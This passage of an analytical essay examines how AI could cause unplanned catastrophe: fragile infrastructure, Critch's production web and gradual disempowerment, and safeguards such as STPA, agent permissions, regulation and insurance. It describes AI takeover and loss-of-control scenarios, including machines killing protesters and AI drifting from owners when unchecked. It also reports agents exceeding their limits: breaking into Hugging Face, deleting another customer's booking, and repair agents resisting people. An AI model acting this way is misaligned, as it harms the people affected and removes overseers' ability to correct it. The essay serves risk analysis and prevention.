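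Shulman also doubted that the world would stay in a half-controlled state for long, because people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to build better-behaved AI. Christiano expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. But the post also suggests that if engineers fixed every minor fault quickly, people could lose the warnings they need, and the first large failure might be irreversible.

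### The fragile-world hypothesis

Manheim (2020), in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that AI seeks anything. If technology keeps developing indefinitely, the hypothesis holds, society will become so fragile that a shock large enough for complete collapse approaches certainty. The argument goes:

1. In at least one critical system, such as farming or transport, new technology keeps increasing efficiency at the expense of resilience.
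2. Growth does not create so much surplus that resilience becomes cheap.
3. Some weaknesses remain hard to find before they cause a failure.
4. People cannot return to simpler technology, because they have scrapped the old equipment and the workers who understood it have left.
5. Failures are rare enough for systems to become very complex before one occurs.
6. When failures come, they spread from system to system or strike many at once.
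7. Therefore, society eventually collapses unless people deliberately make it more resilient.

Manheim treats the first three premises as assumptions and accepts that the hypothesis fails if any of them is false. There is some evidence for the last listed danger, hidden common suppliers. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which the disaster had shut down. Farms show how the fourth premise might come true. A dairy farm that once kept its orders on paper may be unable to feed its cows if it loses access to the servers that hold its stock records.

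An American nuclear weapons programme provides an unintended test of the fourth premise. In the 2000s, the government found that it could no longer make a classified material called Fogbank, because it had kept few records and nearly all the experts had left. Engineers eventually learned to make it again, after at least a year's delay and $69 million in extra spending. So a technique can disappear within about 20 years, but a society that is otherwise working can recover it. Recovery would be harder if the tools needed for it had disappeared too.

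AI could weaken the third premise. It uncovered a very large number of software flaws in 2026, which shows that some hidden weaknesses are becoming much easier to find. Computer networks are a partial counterexample to the first premise, because engineers designed them to survive broken links. Manheim replies that such designs cope only with the faults their engineers expected.

The word "indefinitely" also makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds. If the chance of collapse stayed at 0.1% a year, the cumulative chance would reach 50% after about 690 years and 99% after about 4,600, even if society never became more fragile. The hypothesis supports concern about this century only if fragility is growing quickly, and Manheim does not estimate how fast it is growing.

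### What a claim of permanence has to show

All three arguments explain how a failure could spread better than they explain why nobody could ever reverse it. This is the gap that Sienicki and Sienicki address in their October 2026 analysis. They hold that even widespread infrastructure failure does not by itself show that an outcome is existential. Someone who claims that it is must explain how the failure leads to extinction, to a permanent loss of the capacity to rebuild, or to a permanent loss of human influence over the future. (The last could also happen without any disaster, in an economy that keeps running but not for people.)

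They separate the probability of a catastrophe, p, from the probability Q that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes after it. The probability of reaching one of those outcomes through the catastrophe is then:

p × (1 − Q)

If p were 2% and Q were 99%, the permanent risk would be 0.02%. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate either number, and they warn against judging safety by Q alone. If new safeguards prevented three-quarters of the recoverable catastrophes but none of the permanent ones, Q would fall to about 96%, even though the permanent risk had not changed and the world had become safer overall.

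Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that failure to recover by a certain date does not prove that recovery is impossible. A claim of permanence needs evidence about what would keep people from rebuilding, such as the loss of every usable source of seed, fuel or knowledge. This standard is hard to meet, because nobody can observe that recovery will never happen. It is the right test of whether a collapse is existential, but not of whether to prevent one, since a collapse that lasted two centuries would count as recoverable and still ruin billions of lives.

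### Recovery from past disasters

People have recovered from extraordinary losses. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population from 1347 to 1351. The population took roughly two centuries to recover, but farming, trade and government continued. In Hiroshima, electricity returned to part of the city the day after the atomic bombing, and some trams were running within three days. Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) that most bombed Japanese cities had returned to their former population rank among the country's cities within about 15 years.

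Some losses lasted much longer. After the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks stopped writing for about four centuries. Only a small group of palace scribes seems to have used the script, Linear B, so the skill disappeared with the palaces. An observer in 900 BC, after 300 years without writing, could have wrongly concluded that it would never return. The Greeks later regained writing by adapting the alphabet that the Phoenicians had kept using.

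These cases are only a partial guide to a world without a manual fallback. Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan. Most medieval Europeans farmed, and plague left their tools, fields and animals intact. In rich countries today, only a few per cent of workers farm, and most of them depend on fuel, electronics and purchased seed. The record is also biased towards recovery, since nobody would be alive to study a disaster that killed everyone.

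The best reason to expect recovery is that some parts of the world still depend less on automation than others. About a quarter of the world's workers are in agriculture, many of them with little machinery, and they would keep their skills after a software failure. They could feed themselves and preserve seed and knowledge, though they probably couldn't feed distant cities. That protection would shrink if they came to depend on the same automated systems as everyone else and stopped teaching the older methods.

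## How an automated economy could crowd out human life

People could also lose what they need to live even if nothing in the economy breaks down. As factories produce more every year, they could take over the land, water and energy used to feed people, who would have too little money or power to stop it.

### A story of extinction without a plan to kill

Critch and Tsimerman give the most detailed scenario of this kind, which they present as an avoidable possibility rather than a forecast. It begins in 2026, when language models take over business correspondence, and most of the deaths occur some years after 2030. Each later step depends on assumptions that could fail.

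| Step in the story | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| From 2027, humanoid robots do household, office and delivery work | Robots quickly become cheap and dexterous |
| Some countries give robots legal rights, and AI systems win elections | Legislators let machines earn money and outvote people |
| Robots become the main producers and consumers | Machines buy goods for their own purposes, and little of their income reaches people |
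| Solar panels and other machine infrastructure replace crops | Panels pay better even when food is scarce, and no government protects farmland |
| Pollution that harms people but not machines rises in some regions | Nobody can enforce limits on it |
| Machines kill people who protest violently | Machines control enough force to win |
| Most of the remaining people starve within a few years | The same thing happens everywhere, and people cannot grow food elsewhere |

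The story's legal steps require assumptions at least as strong as its technical steps do. The robots also pledge to give their earnings to charity, so Critch and Tsimerman have to assume that very little of this money feeds hungry people. The last step requires a strong assumption too, because many people would survive if even one large country kept its farms and could defend them.

The scenario becomes violent when machines kill protesters. These killings are deliberate, although they account for few of the deaths. If the protesters would otherwise have won back farmland, the killings also help cause everyone else's starvation. Even if nobody protested, someone would have to keep hungry people off land where they could grow food. Any version in which people can see what is happening to them therefore probably requires force or a credible threat of it.

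### The production web

Andrew Critch told a similar story in 2021 that did not involve robot rights. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, companies adopt software that helps managers make more profitable decisions and soon does most of their work. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with each other, until together they can make everything they need. Critch calls this network a production web.

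At first people benefit. Workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages, and goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. Regulators lose track of the companies once they stop using ordinary money. By the time people agree that the companies' aims threaten human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut down the well-defended factories. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen then run down until nobody can live. (Oxygen is the least plausible item, since burning fuel at today's rate would take more than 10,000 years to use up a third of the supply in the air.)

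Critch retells the story with different details. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of losing the companies as customers. Competition to produce more leads every version to the same ending. Critch compares this to a group that keeps walking to a restaurant even if one person wanders off. Correcting one company or one AI system would not be enough to stop the process.

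The fastest version takes little more than a year. Automated organisations build factories that each produce five more a day, so one factory could become about 280,000 within a week if materials allowed. It also involves force, with armed drones pressing political leaders to give up their nuclear weapons.

Paul Christiano asked Critch why the companies would let their own shareholders die. He argued that a company whose AI did what its owners wanted could trade and grow just as fast, then spend the proceeds on them. Critch replied that boards would let the AI consult them less and less because consultation slows a company down, and that each board would wish the others would stop doing this. Christiano answered that an AI that drifts from its owners' wishes whenever they stop checking is badly aligned. If he is right, making each AI system do what its owners want would remove most of the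 danger. Critch's view implies that companies and governments also need a way to agree on limits.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to culture and government. They start from the observation that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without them. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate. The argument then runs as follows:

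1. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems depend on their work.
2. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply removes this dependence.
3. The systems then drift away from what people want, and AI follows any harmful incentives more effectively than people did.
4. Losing influence in one area weakens it in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for instance, can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.
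5. In the end people can no longer command resources, perhaps not even enough to stay alive.

An automated economy could crowd out human life without any AI seeking power. Chin also classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, and describes how job losses could leave people unable to afford basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy. The absolute kind could happen because machines outbid people for land and energy or because suppliers stop making what people need. Wages might not fall early enough to provide much warning. In an illustration inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise as automation spreads and collapse only shortly before it is complete.

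The best real-world evidence for the argument comes from rentier states, whose governments rely on oil revenue or similar income. These governments need less from their citizens and often give them less say. However, Norway has remained democratic despite its large oil revenue. Citizens of the Gulf monarchies have little political power but are not short of food. Rentier states therefore offer better support for the prediction that people would lose influence than for the prediction that they would starve.

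In 2024, Critch estimated a 50% chance of human extinction through a gradual loss of control, with the last people most likely to die between 2040 and 2050. Kulveit and colleagues quote this estimate, but it is a personal judgement and they offer no calculation to check it.

### How people could be outbid for food

Machines can make more tractors and fertiliser, but not much more land. Suppose automated companies reinvest all their income, wealth grows in proportion to the share of income reinvested, and land prices rise in line with the companies' wealth. The table shows how people who own shares but no land would fare by the time the companies are 10,000 times as rich as today.

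| Share of income people reinvest | Their wealth, compared with today | Land they could buy, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,300 times | 63% |
| 80% | 1,600 times | 16% |
| 50% | 100 times | 1% |
| 0% | The same | 0.01% |

People who reinvest half their income become a hundred times richer but can buy only a hundredth as much land. They could still eat well if cheap energy and better technology made it possible to produce food on very little land. People who already own a farm would be safe as long as nobody could take it from them or tax them out of it.

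People have starved in this way without AI. Between two and three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, although Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bengal had only about 5% less food that year than its average over the previous five years. Wartime spending pushed up the price of rice, and farm labourers' wages did not keep pace. Some historians think the shortage was worse than Sen's figures suggest, but purchasing power still strongly affected who starved.

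### Limits set by heat and land

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The world uses about 20 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts), and the Earth's surface covers about 510 trillion square metres:

20 trillion W / 510 trillion m² = about 0.04 W/m²

The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air, less the cooling effect of some pollution, warm the planet by about 3 W/m². Waste heat would match that if energy use grew about 75-fold (3 / 0.04). That is slightly more than six doublings, which would take about 145 years at 3% growth a year.

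An effect of that size would roughly double the warming influence people already live with, which would be harmful but far from enough to make the whole planet lethal. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated in *An Adaptability Limit to Climate Change Due to Heat Stress* (2010) that warming of 11°C to 12°C would bring deadly heat to most of the places where people now live. If each extra W/m² eventually warms the planet by about 0.75°C, that much warming would take roughly 15 W/m², or 375 times today's energy use.

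| Annual growth in energy use | Years until waste heat reaches 3 W/m² | Years until it reaches 15 W/m² |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 145 | 200 |
| 10% | 45 | 62 |
| 30% | 16 | 23 |

For waste heat to reach the deadly level this century, the world's energy use would have to grow by more than 8% a year until 2100. China's economy grew faster than that for about three decades after 1980, but the world economy has never grown so fast for so long.

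The calculation assumes energy sources such as nuclear power and fossil fuels, which release heat from energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels mostly capture sunlight that the ground would have turned into heat anyway. If a field absorbs 80% of the sunlight and a panel absorbs 95%, covering the field with panels adds heat equal to 15% of the sunlight. If the panels convert 20% of the sunlight into electricity, they add 0.75 units of heat for each unit of electricity, compared with about three for a nuclear plant.

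If machines ran on solar power, they would run short of land long before the heat became deadly. The ground receives an average of about 185 W/m² of sunlight, so panels that are 20% efficient would produce about 37 W/m². Generating 75 times today's energy use would take about 40 million square kilometres, which is more than a quarter of the world's land and about two and a half times the area under crops. But deserts are sunnier than most farmland and usually cheaper. Covering the Sahara alone with panels could supply about 23 times today's energy use, enough for roughly a century of growth at 3%.

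Farmland near cities and power lines could face competition from more profitable uses much sooner. Suppose a hectare of solar panels generates 1,200 megawatt-hours a year, which sell for $30 each, while a hectare of wheat yields 8 tonnes at $220 a tonne. The panels bring in $36,000 and the wheat about $1,800. Farmers still grow wheat because panels and grid connections are expensive, demand for electricity is limited and planning rules restrict building. If too many fields were converted, the price of wheat would rise until farming was profitable again, but only if hungry people could afford to pay more.

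In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe extinction as a by-product of much faster expansion. In their account, a superintelligent AI builds ever more infrastructure for its own purposes, and people die because it has no reason to leave them what they need. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says such an AI would wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations". Direct killing would be intended, so only the side effect could count as unplanned. Unlike Critch's production web, which can arise from ordinary competition between companies, this scenario requires an AI powerful enough to override everyone else.

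### Could everyone die by accident?

In 2025, researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND studied whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that none of these scenarios "could happen by accident". An AI would have to adopt human extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems it needed, persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and keep running after society collapsed.

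People are hard to wipe out because they are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. Vermeer calculated that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Some people would probably survive even if the world's entire nuclear arsenal were used. Warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

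Those gases are the RAND threat most like an industrial by-product, because factories already make them. The world emits about 9,000 tonnes a year of sulphur hexafluoride, one of the strongest. At that rate, releasing 300 million tonnes would take more than 30,000 years. If emissions grew by 10% a year, it would take about 85 years, which would still leave people a lot of time to notice the increase.

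RAND's researchers asked whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed, so their scenarios assumed intent. They did not study an economy that takes over people's land. In a production web, companies already control factories and can run them without people. The companies don't need to hide anything while customers welcome their cheap goods, and competition can drive them to expand even if nobody wants to kill anyone.

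Still, RAND's point about dispersed populations applies here too. Profit-seeking companies would take the most valuable land first and have little reason to bother a few thousand people on a cold island. An automated economy could therefore kill billions of people much more easily than it could kill everyone, unless it also poisoned or overheated the whole planet.

### Would people have time to respond?

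The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Better models have little effect until companies turn them into products and organisations learn to work differently. Factories took roughly 40 years to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Safety rules further slow adoption in areas where mistakes can kill people.

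Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge. As AI does more of the work, more jobs will consist of giving it tasks and checking the results. Companies have good reason to keep control, because an AI that ignores instructions loses them money and attracts regulators. On this view, governments will have time to deal with harms as they appear.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires no sudden jump in what AI can do, so it is compatible with slow adoption. The more important disagreement is about control. A company has a financial reason to keep its AI obedient, but it may still profit when that AI serves it at other people's expense. The incentives Narayanan and Kapoor describe therefore protect owners better than they protect people who own nothing.

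Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. People who lose their jobs or cannot afford food organise, strike and vote. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect automated policing and corporate influence to weaken it. Jedlička is right that they give little weight to the ways it might succeed. But opposition would not guarantee a peaceful outcome, and Jedlička suggests that just expecting very advanced AI could cause serious social conflict.

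### Owners, customers and governments

People who own the machines receive the profits and can buy food without wages. Many people own no shares, but supporting them need not cost much. Giving everyone in the world $1,000 a year for food would take about 7% of today's global output, and only 0.7% if the economy grew tenfold and food prices stayed the same. Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution would create a political problem even if it solved the economic one, because people who live on state payments lose much of their power over the state. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its great wealth.

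Companies also need customers. Automated firms could sell to each other for a while, building machines that only build more machines, but their human owners would have little reason to want that indefinitely, since they could spend the profits on themselves. An economy without human customers is therefore plausible only if the owners have lost control of their companies or the law lets AI systems own property.

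According to the theory of comparative advantage, people could still gain from trading with machines that were better at everything, because the machines would be best used where their advantage was greatest, but the theory does not guarantee people a wage they can live on. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960, because engines did the same work more cheaply. Unlike horses, people can own property and vote, so their survival might come to depend on keeping those rights.

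Governments could protect farmland, limit pollution and tax automated companies. Carl Shulman argued in reply to Critch that a few governments control most of the world's economy and armed force, and that they already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. He added that honest AI advisers, if governments had them, would warn of the danger. Critch answered that the danger might grow in steps too small to trigger a response, as each country loosened control to keep up with its rivals.

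That may be true of the early steps, but famine is hard to overlook. Sen observed that famines do not occur in functioning democracies, because governments that face voters and a free press have strong reasons to prevent them. Food prices would probably rise for years before the last farms closed. For most people to starve, governments would have to lose the ability or the will to act before then, perhaps while most people were still comfortable.

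## How unplanned harm is prevented and contained

Most safeguards stop one of the steps that lead from an incomplete objective to a disaster. Hazard analysis can catch a dangerous design before anyone uses it, permissions limit an agent's side effects, staged releases keep a fault from reaching everyone at once, and spare capacity allows time for repairs. Penalties for side effects would act earliest, by changing the objective, but researchers have tested them mainly in small simulated worlds.

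### Hazard analysis before deployment

Engineers traditionally look for hazards by asking which parts could break. This misses accidents in which every part works as designed, such as the sudden loss of data-centre demand in Virginia. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find both kinds. The analysts take four steps:

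1. They name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous conditions, that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, which commands it can give and what feedback it receives.
3. They ask when each command would be unsafe.
4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about.

Take an AI dispatcher that decides when a power company's reserve gas plants run. The hazard is a grid with less power than its customers need. STPA recognises only four types of unsafe control action:

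| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | The dispatcher starts no reserve plants before the evening peak |
| The command is wrong or inadequate | It starts one plant when the grid needs three |
| The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It starts the plants after the grid's frequency has already dropped |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | It stops running the plants while demand could still return |

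The situation in the last row can arise without any fault. Data centres using 1,500 megawatts switch to their own generators after a disturbance. The meters correctly show the drop in demand, so the dispatcher shuts down three 500-megawatt plants that take two hours to restart. Half an hour later the data centres reconnect, and the grid is 1,500 megawatts short. The analysts would then require that the dispatcher not shut down a plant if disconnected customers could return before the plant could restart. They would also notice that the dispatcher has no way to detect which customers are waiting to reconnect.

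In a December 2024 article for USENIX, a computing association, Google engineers described an outage caused by a program that saved computing capacity by cutting the quota of any internal service that consistently used less than its share. In 2021 the program received wrong usage data and calculated a quota far below what a critical service needed. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it never notified anyone. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage. The engineers had paid a lot of attention to how the program calculated quotas and much less to the data it relied on.

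Google says its STPA analyses each took a matter of engineer-weeks and together found hundreds of dangerous scenarios in time to fix them. This is the company's own account, and it does not compare outage rates with and without STPA. Leveson and John Thomas report in the *STPA Handbook* (2018) that in comparative tests STPA has found everything older methods did and more, especially problems involving software. They also have a stake in the method, and finding more scenarios does not necessarily prevent more accidents.

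The evidence for AI systems is thinner. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) noted that there was little empirical work on system-level hazard analysis for AI. It adapted STPA to systems whose workings are opaque and whose abilities are uncertain. It found that the method could detect sources of harm in both development and operation, but did not test whether using it reduced accidents.

STPA is easiest to apply when analysts can list every command a controller might give. They cannot do this for a language-model agent with general access to a computer, so restricting the agent's access also makes it easier to analyse. The method can miss anything outside the analysts' diagram, such as how a power company's customers have set their backup systems, which the company might never learn.

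### Limiting what an agent can do

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand helped write, advises organisations to give an agent only the access its task requires. For now, it recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks. It also recommends that a person approve any action that would do a lot of damage or be hard to reverse, and that the system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

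Approving an agent's actions takes staff time. If an agent takes 500 actions a day and 5% need approval, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each needs 50 minutes a day. If half need approval, the reviewer needs more than eight hours and will be tempted to approve requests without reading them. A company can avoid this work by giving the agent broader access, but then it loses the protection that approval provides. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to reduce friction and reviews its permissions only once, when it installs the agent.

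Making actions reversible allows people to correct mistakes that permissions fail to prevent. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task and could not undo the change. Keeping deleted entries for a day would have made this easy to repair. In office work, storage costs little and short delays do little harm, but nobody can undo a power cut to a hospital. An undo period is also useless if nobody learns of the change before the period ends, as Google discovered.

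The best experimental evidence for limits on agents still comes from the simulated Beer Game, where a spending cap lowered costs most in the worst runs.

### Slowing changes and stopping them

Staged release gives a change to a few users first, which limits a common-mode failure if the change is faulty. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google staff, reports that roughly 70% of the company's outages came from changes to running systems. Catching bad changes early could therefore prevent a lot of harm, although the figure does not measure how many bad changes staged release catches. Staged release works best for faults that appear quickly, unlike the defect behind Microsoft's November 2026 outage, which took months to surface.

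An automatic halt acts later, when a system is already misbehaving. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises operators using AI in industrial control to set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people.

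Halts work well in share trading because most trades can wait. They are riskier where stopping does harm, or where many systems stop for the same reason, as Virginia's data centres and Waymo's cars did. Telling an agent to stop and ask a human is a good rule when only one agent follows it, but it can be a bad rule when thousands do. Designers could vary the thresholds at which systems stop, or give each system a safe way to continue at reduced speed.

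### Containing and outlasting a failure

Dividing a network into isolated zones can keep a cascade from spreading. In the blackout of August 2003, Ontario lost power but neighbouring Québec did not. Québec's grid connects to its neighbours mainly through direct-current links, which did not pass on the disturbance. But isolation also limits outside help. The Texas grid has few links to its neighbours, so it could import little power during the freeze of February 2021. Zones can also fail to contain a problem, as Microsoft's did in November 2026.

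A system that relies on duplicate equipment is vulnerable while one copy is out of use. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the GCP europe-west2-b outage* describes a failure at a Google data centre in October 2026. Engineers had disconnected one of its two power feeds for maintenance when a cable fault cut the other. Batteries took over for a few minutes, but the emergency generators did not start because sensors showed a good voltage. In STPA's terms, a necessary command (to start the generators) was not given because the feedback was misleading.

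Using several suppliers costs more and requires staff to maintain more than one system. It may also fail to protect a company if the suppliers all depend on the same source, as the makers of car paint did in 2011. After that year's tsunami, Toyota asked its suppliers to hold two to six months' stock of computer chips. This reserve helped Toyota keep its factories running through the early part of the 2021 chip shortage while competitors cut production. But the shortage outlasted the reserve, and by September Toyota also had to cut its planned output by 40%.

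If automation stays down for longer than the reserves last, people have to do the work. In March 2019, ransomware disabled computers across Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company. Many of its plants kept producing because workers switched to manual operation, although the attack still cost the company roughly $70 million. The attack was deliberate, but a faulty update could have disabled the same machines. CISA recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses. Practising manual control for one shift in fifty would take 2% of a utility crew's working time, and the utility could easily cut that practice during a decade without serious failures.

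### When the agent does the repairs

Companies increasingly want AI agents to keep their systems running. Boris Tane, who has founded a company on this premise, argues that agents should respond first to every fault and call a person only when they meet something genuinely new. In Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), a blog post from August, the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein expects this to work in many cases and then cause a new kind of incident. The argument goes as follows:

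1. A controller has to be complex if it is to handle many different faults. This makes AI agents suitable for the job but also makes their behaviour hard to predict.
2. Agents can repair systems only if they have permission to act without waiting for people.
3. Eventually a fault will be too complicated for them. They may not recognise this and call for help, but try repairs that make it worse.
4. People will then arrive late to a problem that was already too hard for the agents, with the effects of the failed repairs on top. They may even have to fight agents that keep trying.

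Hochstein doubts that better models will solve this, because more capable agents may behave in more complex ways without becoming more like human colleagues. As evidence, Hochstein cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, pursuing a goal by means no reasonable colleague would use. The incident is not an example of agents botching a repair, and Hochstein presents the argument as a forecast.

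A reader of the post pointed to Knight Capital's botched fix. People made that mistake, so agents should be compared with people under the same pressure. Suppose a company has 100 faults a year and people take an hour to fix each one. Agents fix 95 of them in five minutes each, hand four to people, and turn the last into a 48-hour outage. Total downtime falls from 100 hours to about 60, but the longest outage grows from one hour to 48, which is too long for a customer with eight hours of battery power.

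A company should also judge its agents by their worst repairs, because the average hides the danger here. It could stop an agent after two failed attempts and give staff a way to revoke the agent's access without relying on the broken system. Another reader warned that an agent restarting a failing service every night keeps it available but hides the underlying fault from the people who might fix it.

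### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to serve as safety components in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

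The Act's preamble describes safety components narrowly, as systems that protect infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, such as water pressure monitors. The AI dispatcher in the earlier example might therefore fall outside the rules, even though it could do far more damage than a monitor.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce "systemic risks", secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean a large-scale harm linked to the abilities of such models, not the failure of a whole system. The EU's voluntary code of practice requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control;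 cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The accidental failure of every service that uses one model is not on the list, although signatories must also look for other risks.

CISA's voluntary guidance is more specific about physical equipment. It says that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. It recommends sending data out of a control network for AI to analyse, without giving the AI permanent access to the network, and keeping a person involved wherever AI actively controls equipment. It also warns that AI can link actions more tightly and so raise the risk of cascading failure.

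These rules differ in how well they reach harm that no single provider causes:

| Rule | Who has to act | Reach beyond a single provider |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the provider of each system | Very little, since each provider assesses its own system |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer of each model | Partial: it can cover a flaw shared by all of one model's users, but hardly covers interactions between different companies' models |
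| CISA's guidance | The owner of each plant, voluntarily | Partial: owners consider cascades within their own operations |
| NERC's planned standards for large computing sites | Companies across the North American grid | Good, but only for electricity |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Financial firms, and supervisors who oversee their most important technology suppliers | Good, but only for finance |

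Sector-specific rules reach further because one authority can see how many organisations depend on the same supplier or would react to the same disturbance. No comparable authority watches for failures that spread from electricity to payments to hospitals. It is too early to judge the AI Act's effect on accidents because its main duties for infrastructure have not yet taken effect.

### Insurance and simultaneous losses

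Insurance normally pays for accidents and gives companies a reason to prevent them. But Jergler (2026) reported in July, in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, that many insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use a standard form that excludes bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI from general liability policies, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. The form is optional, and Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) notes that cyber or property insurance may still cover a supply-chain disruption caused by a logistics platform's failure.

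Many insurance policies do not mention AI. This could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). But broad AI exclusions could also create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

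Insurers can cope with large losses more easily than with simultaneous ones. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of making a $1 million claim, pays out $10 million a year on average. If the claims are independent, it will pay $20 million or less in about 998 years out of 1,000. If they all come from a flaw in one shared AI model, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

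Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. They cannot price a failure in a widely used model that triggers thousands of claims at once. The cover on sale is much smaller than $400 million. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reported that the reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, and that some in the industry want the US government to guarantee larger liabilities. A government guarantee would compensate more victims, but without safety conditions it could give developers less reason to be careful.

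PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* suggests that insurers could become private regulators by demanding permission controls, human approval and monitoring before they cover an agent. But the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (2021) that cyber insurance had done less to improve security than many people had hoped. There is no good evidence yet on whether AI insurance makes accidents rarer. An insurer that checks each customer separately may also approve many well-run companies that all depend on the same model.

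### Incident reporting and its gaps

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to property or the environment, and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Providers must report such a disruption within two days of learning about it, and most other incidents within 15 days. But engineers eventually reverse almost every outage, so on a literal reading, a three-day blackout that killed nobody might not count as an irreversible disruption, although it could still qualify if it caused serious harm to property. Because the duty covers only high-risk systems, it will have little practical effect on infrastructure before December 2027.

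California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The AI must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime. A blackout caused by an ordinary forecasting error would probably not qualify, even if it killed more than 50 people.

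Both laws focus mainly on harm that has already happened, but near misses can reveal the same weaknesses sooner. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots about the confusing instructions, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and all 92 people on board died. In 1976 the US government set up a confidential system, run by NASA, through which pilots and controllers can report near misses with some protection from penalties. Flying has become much safer since then, but many other things also changed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from reporting.

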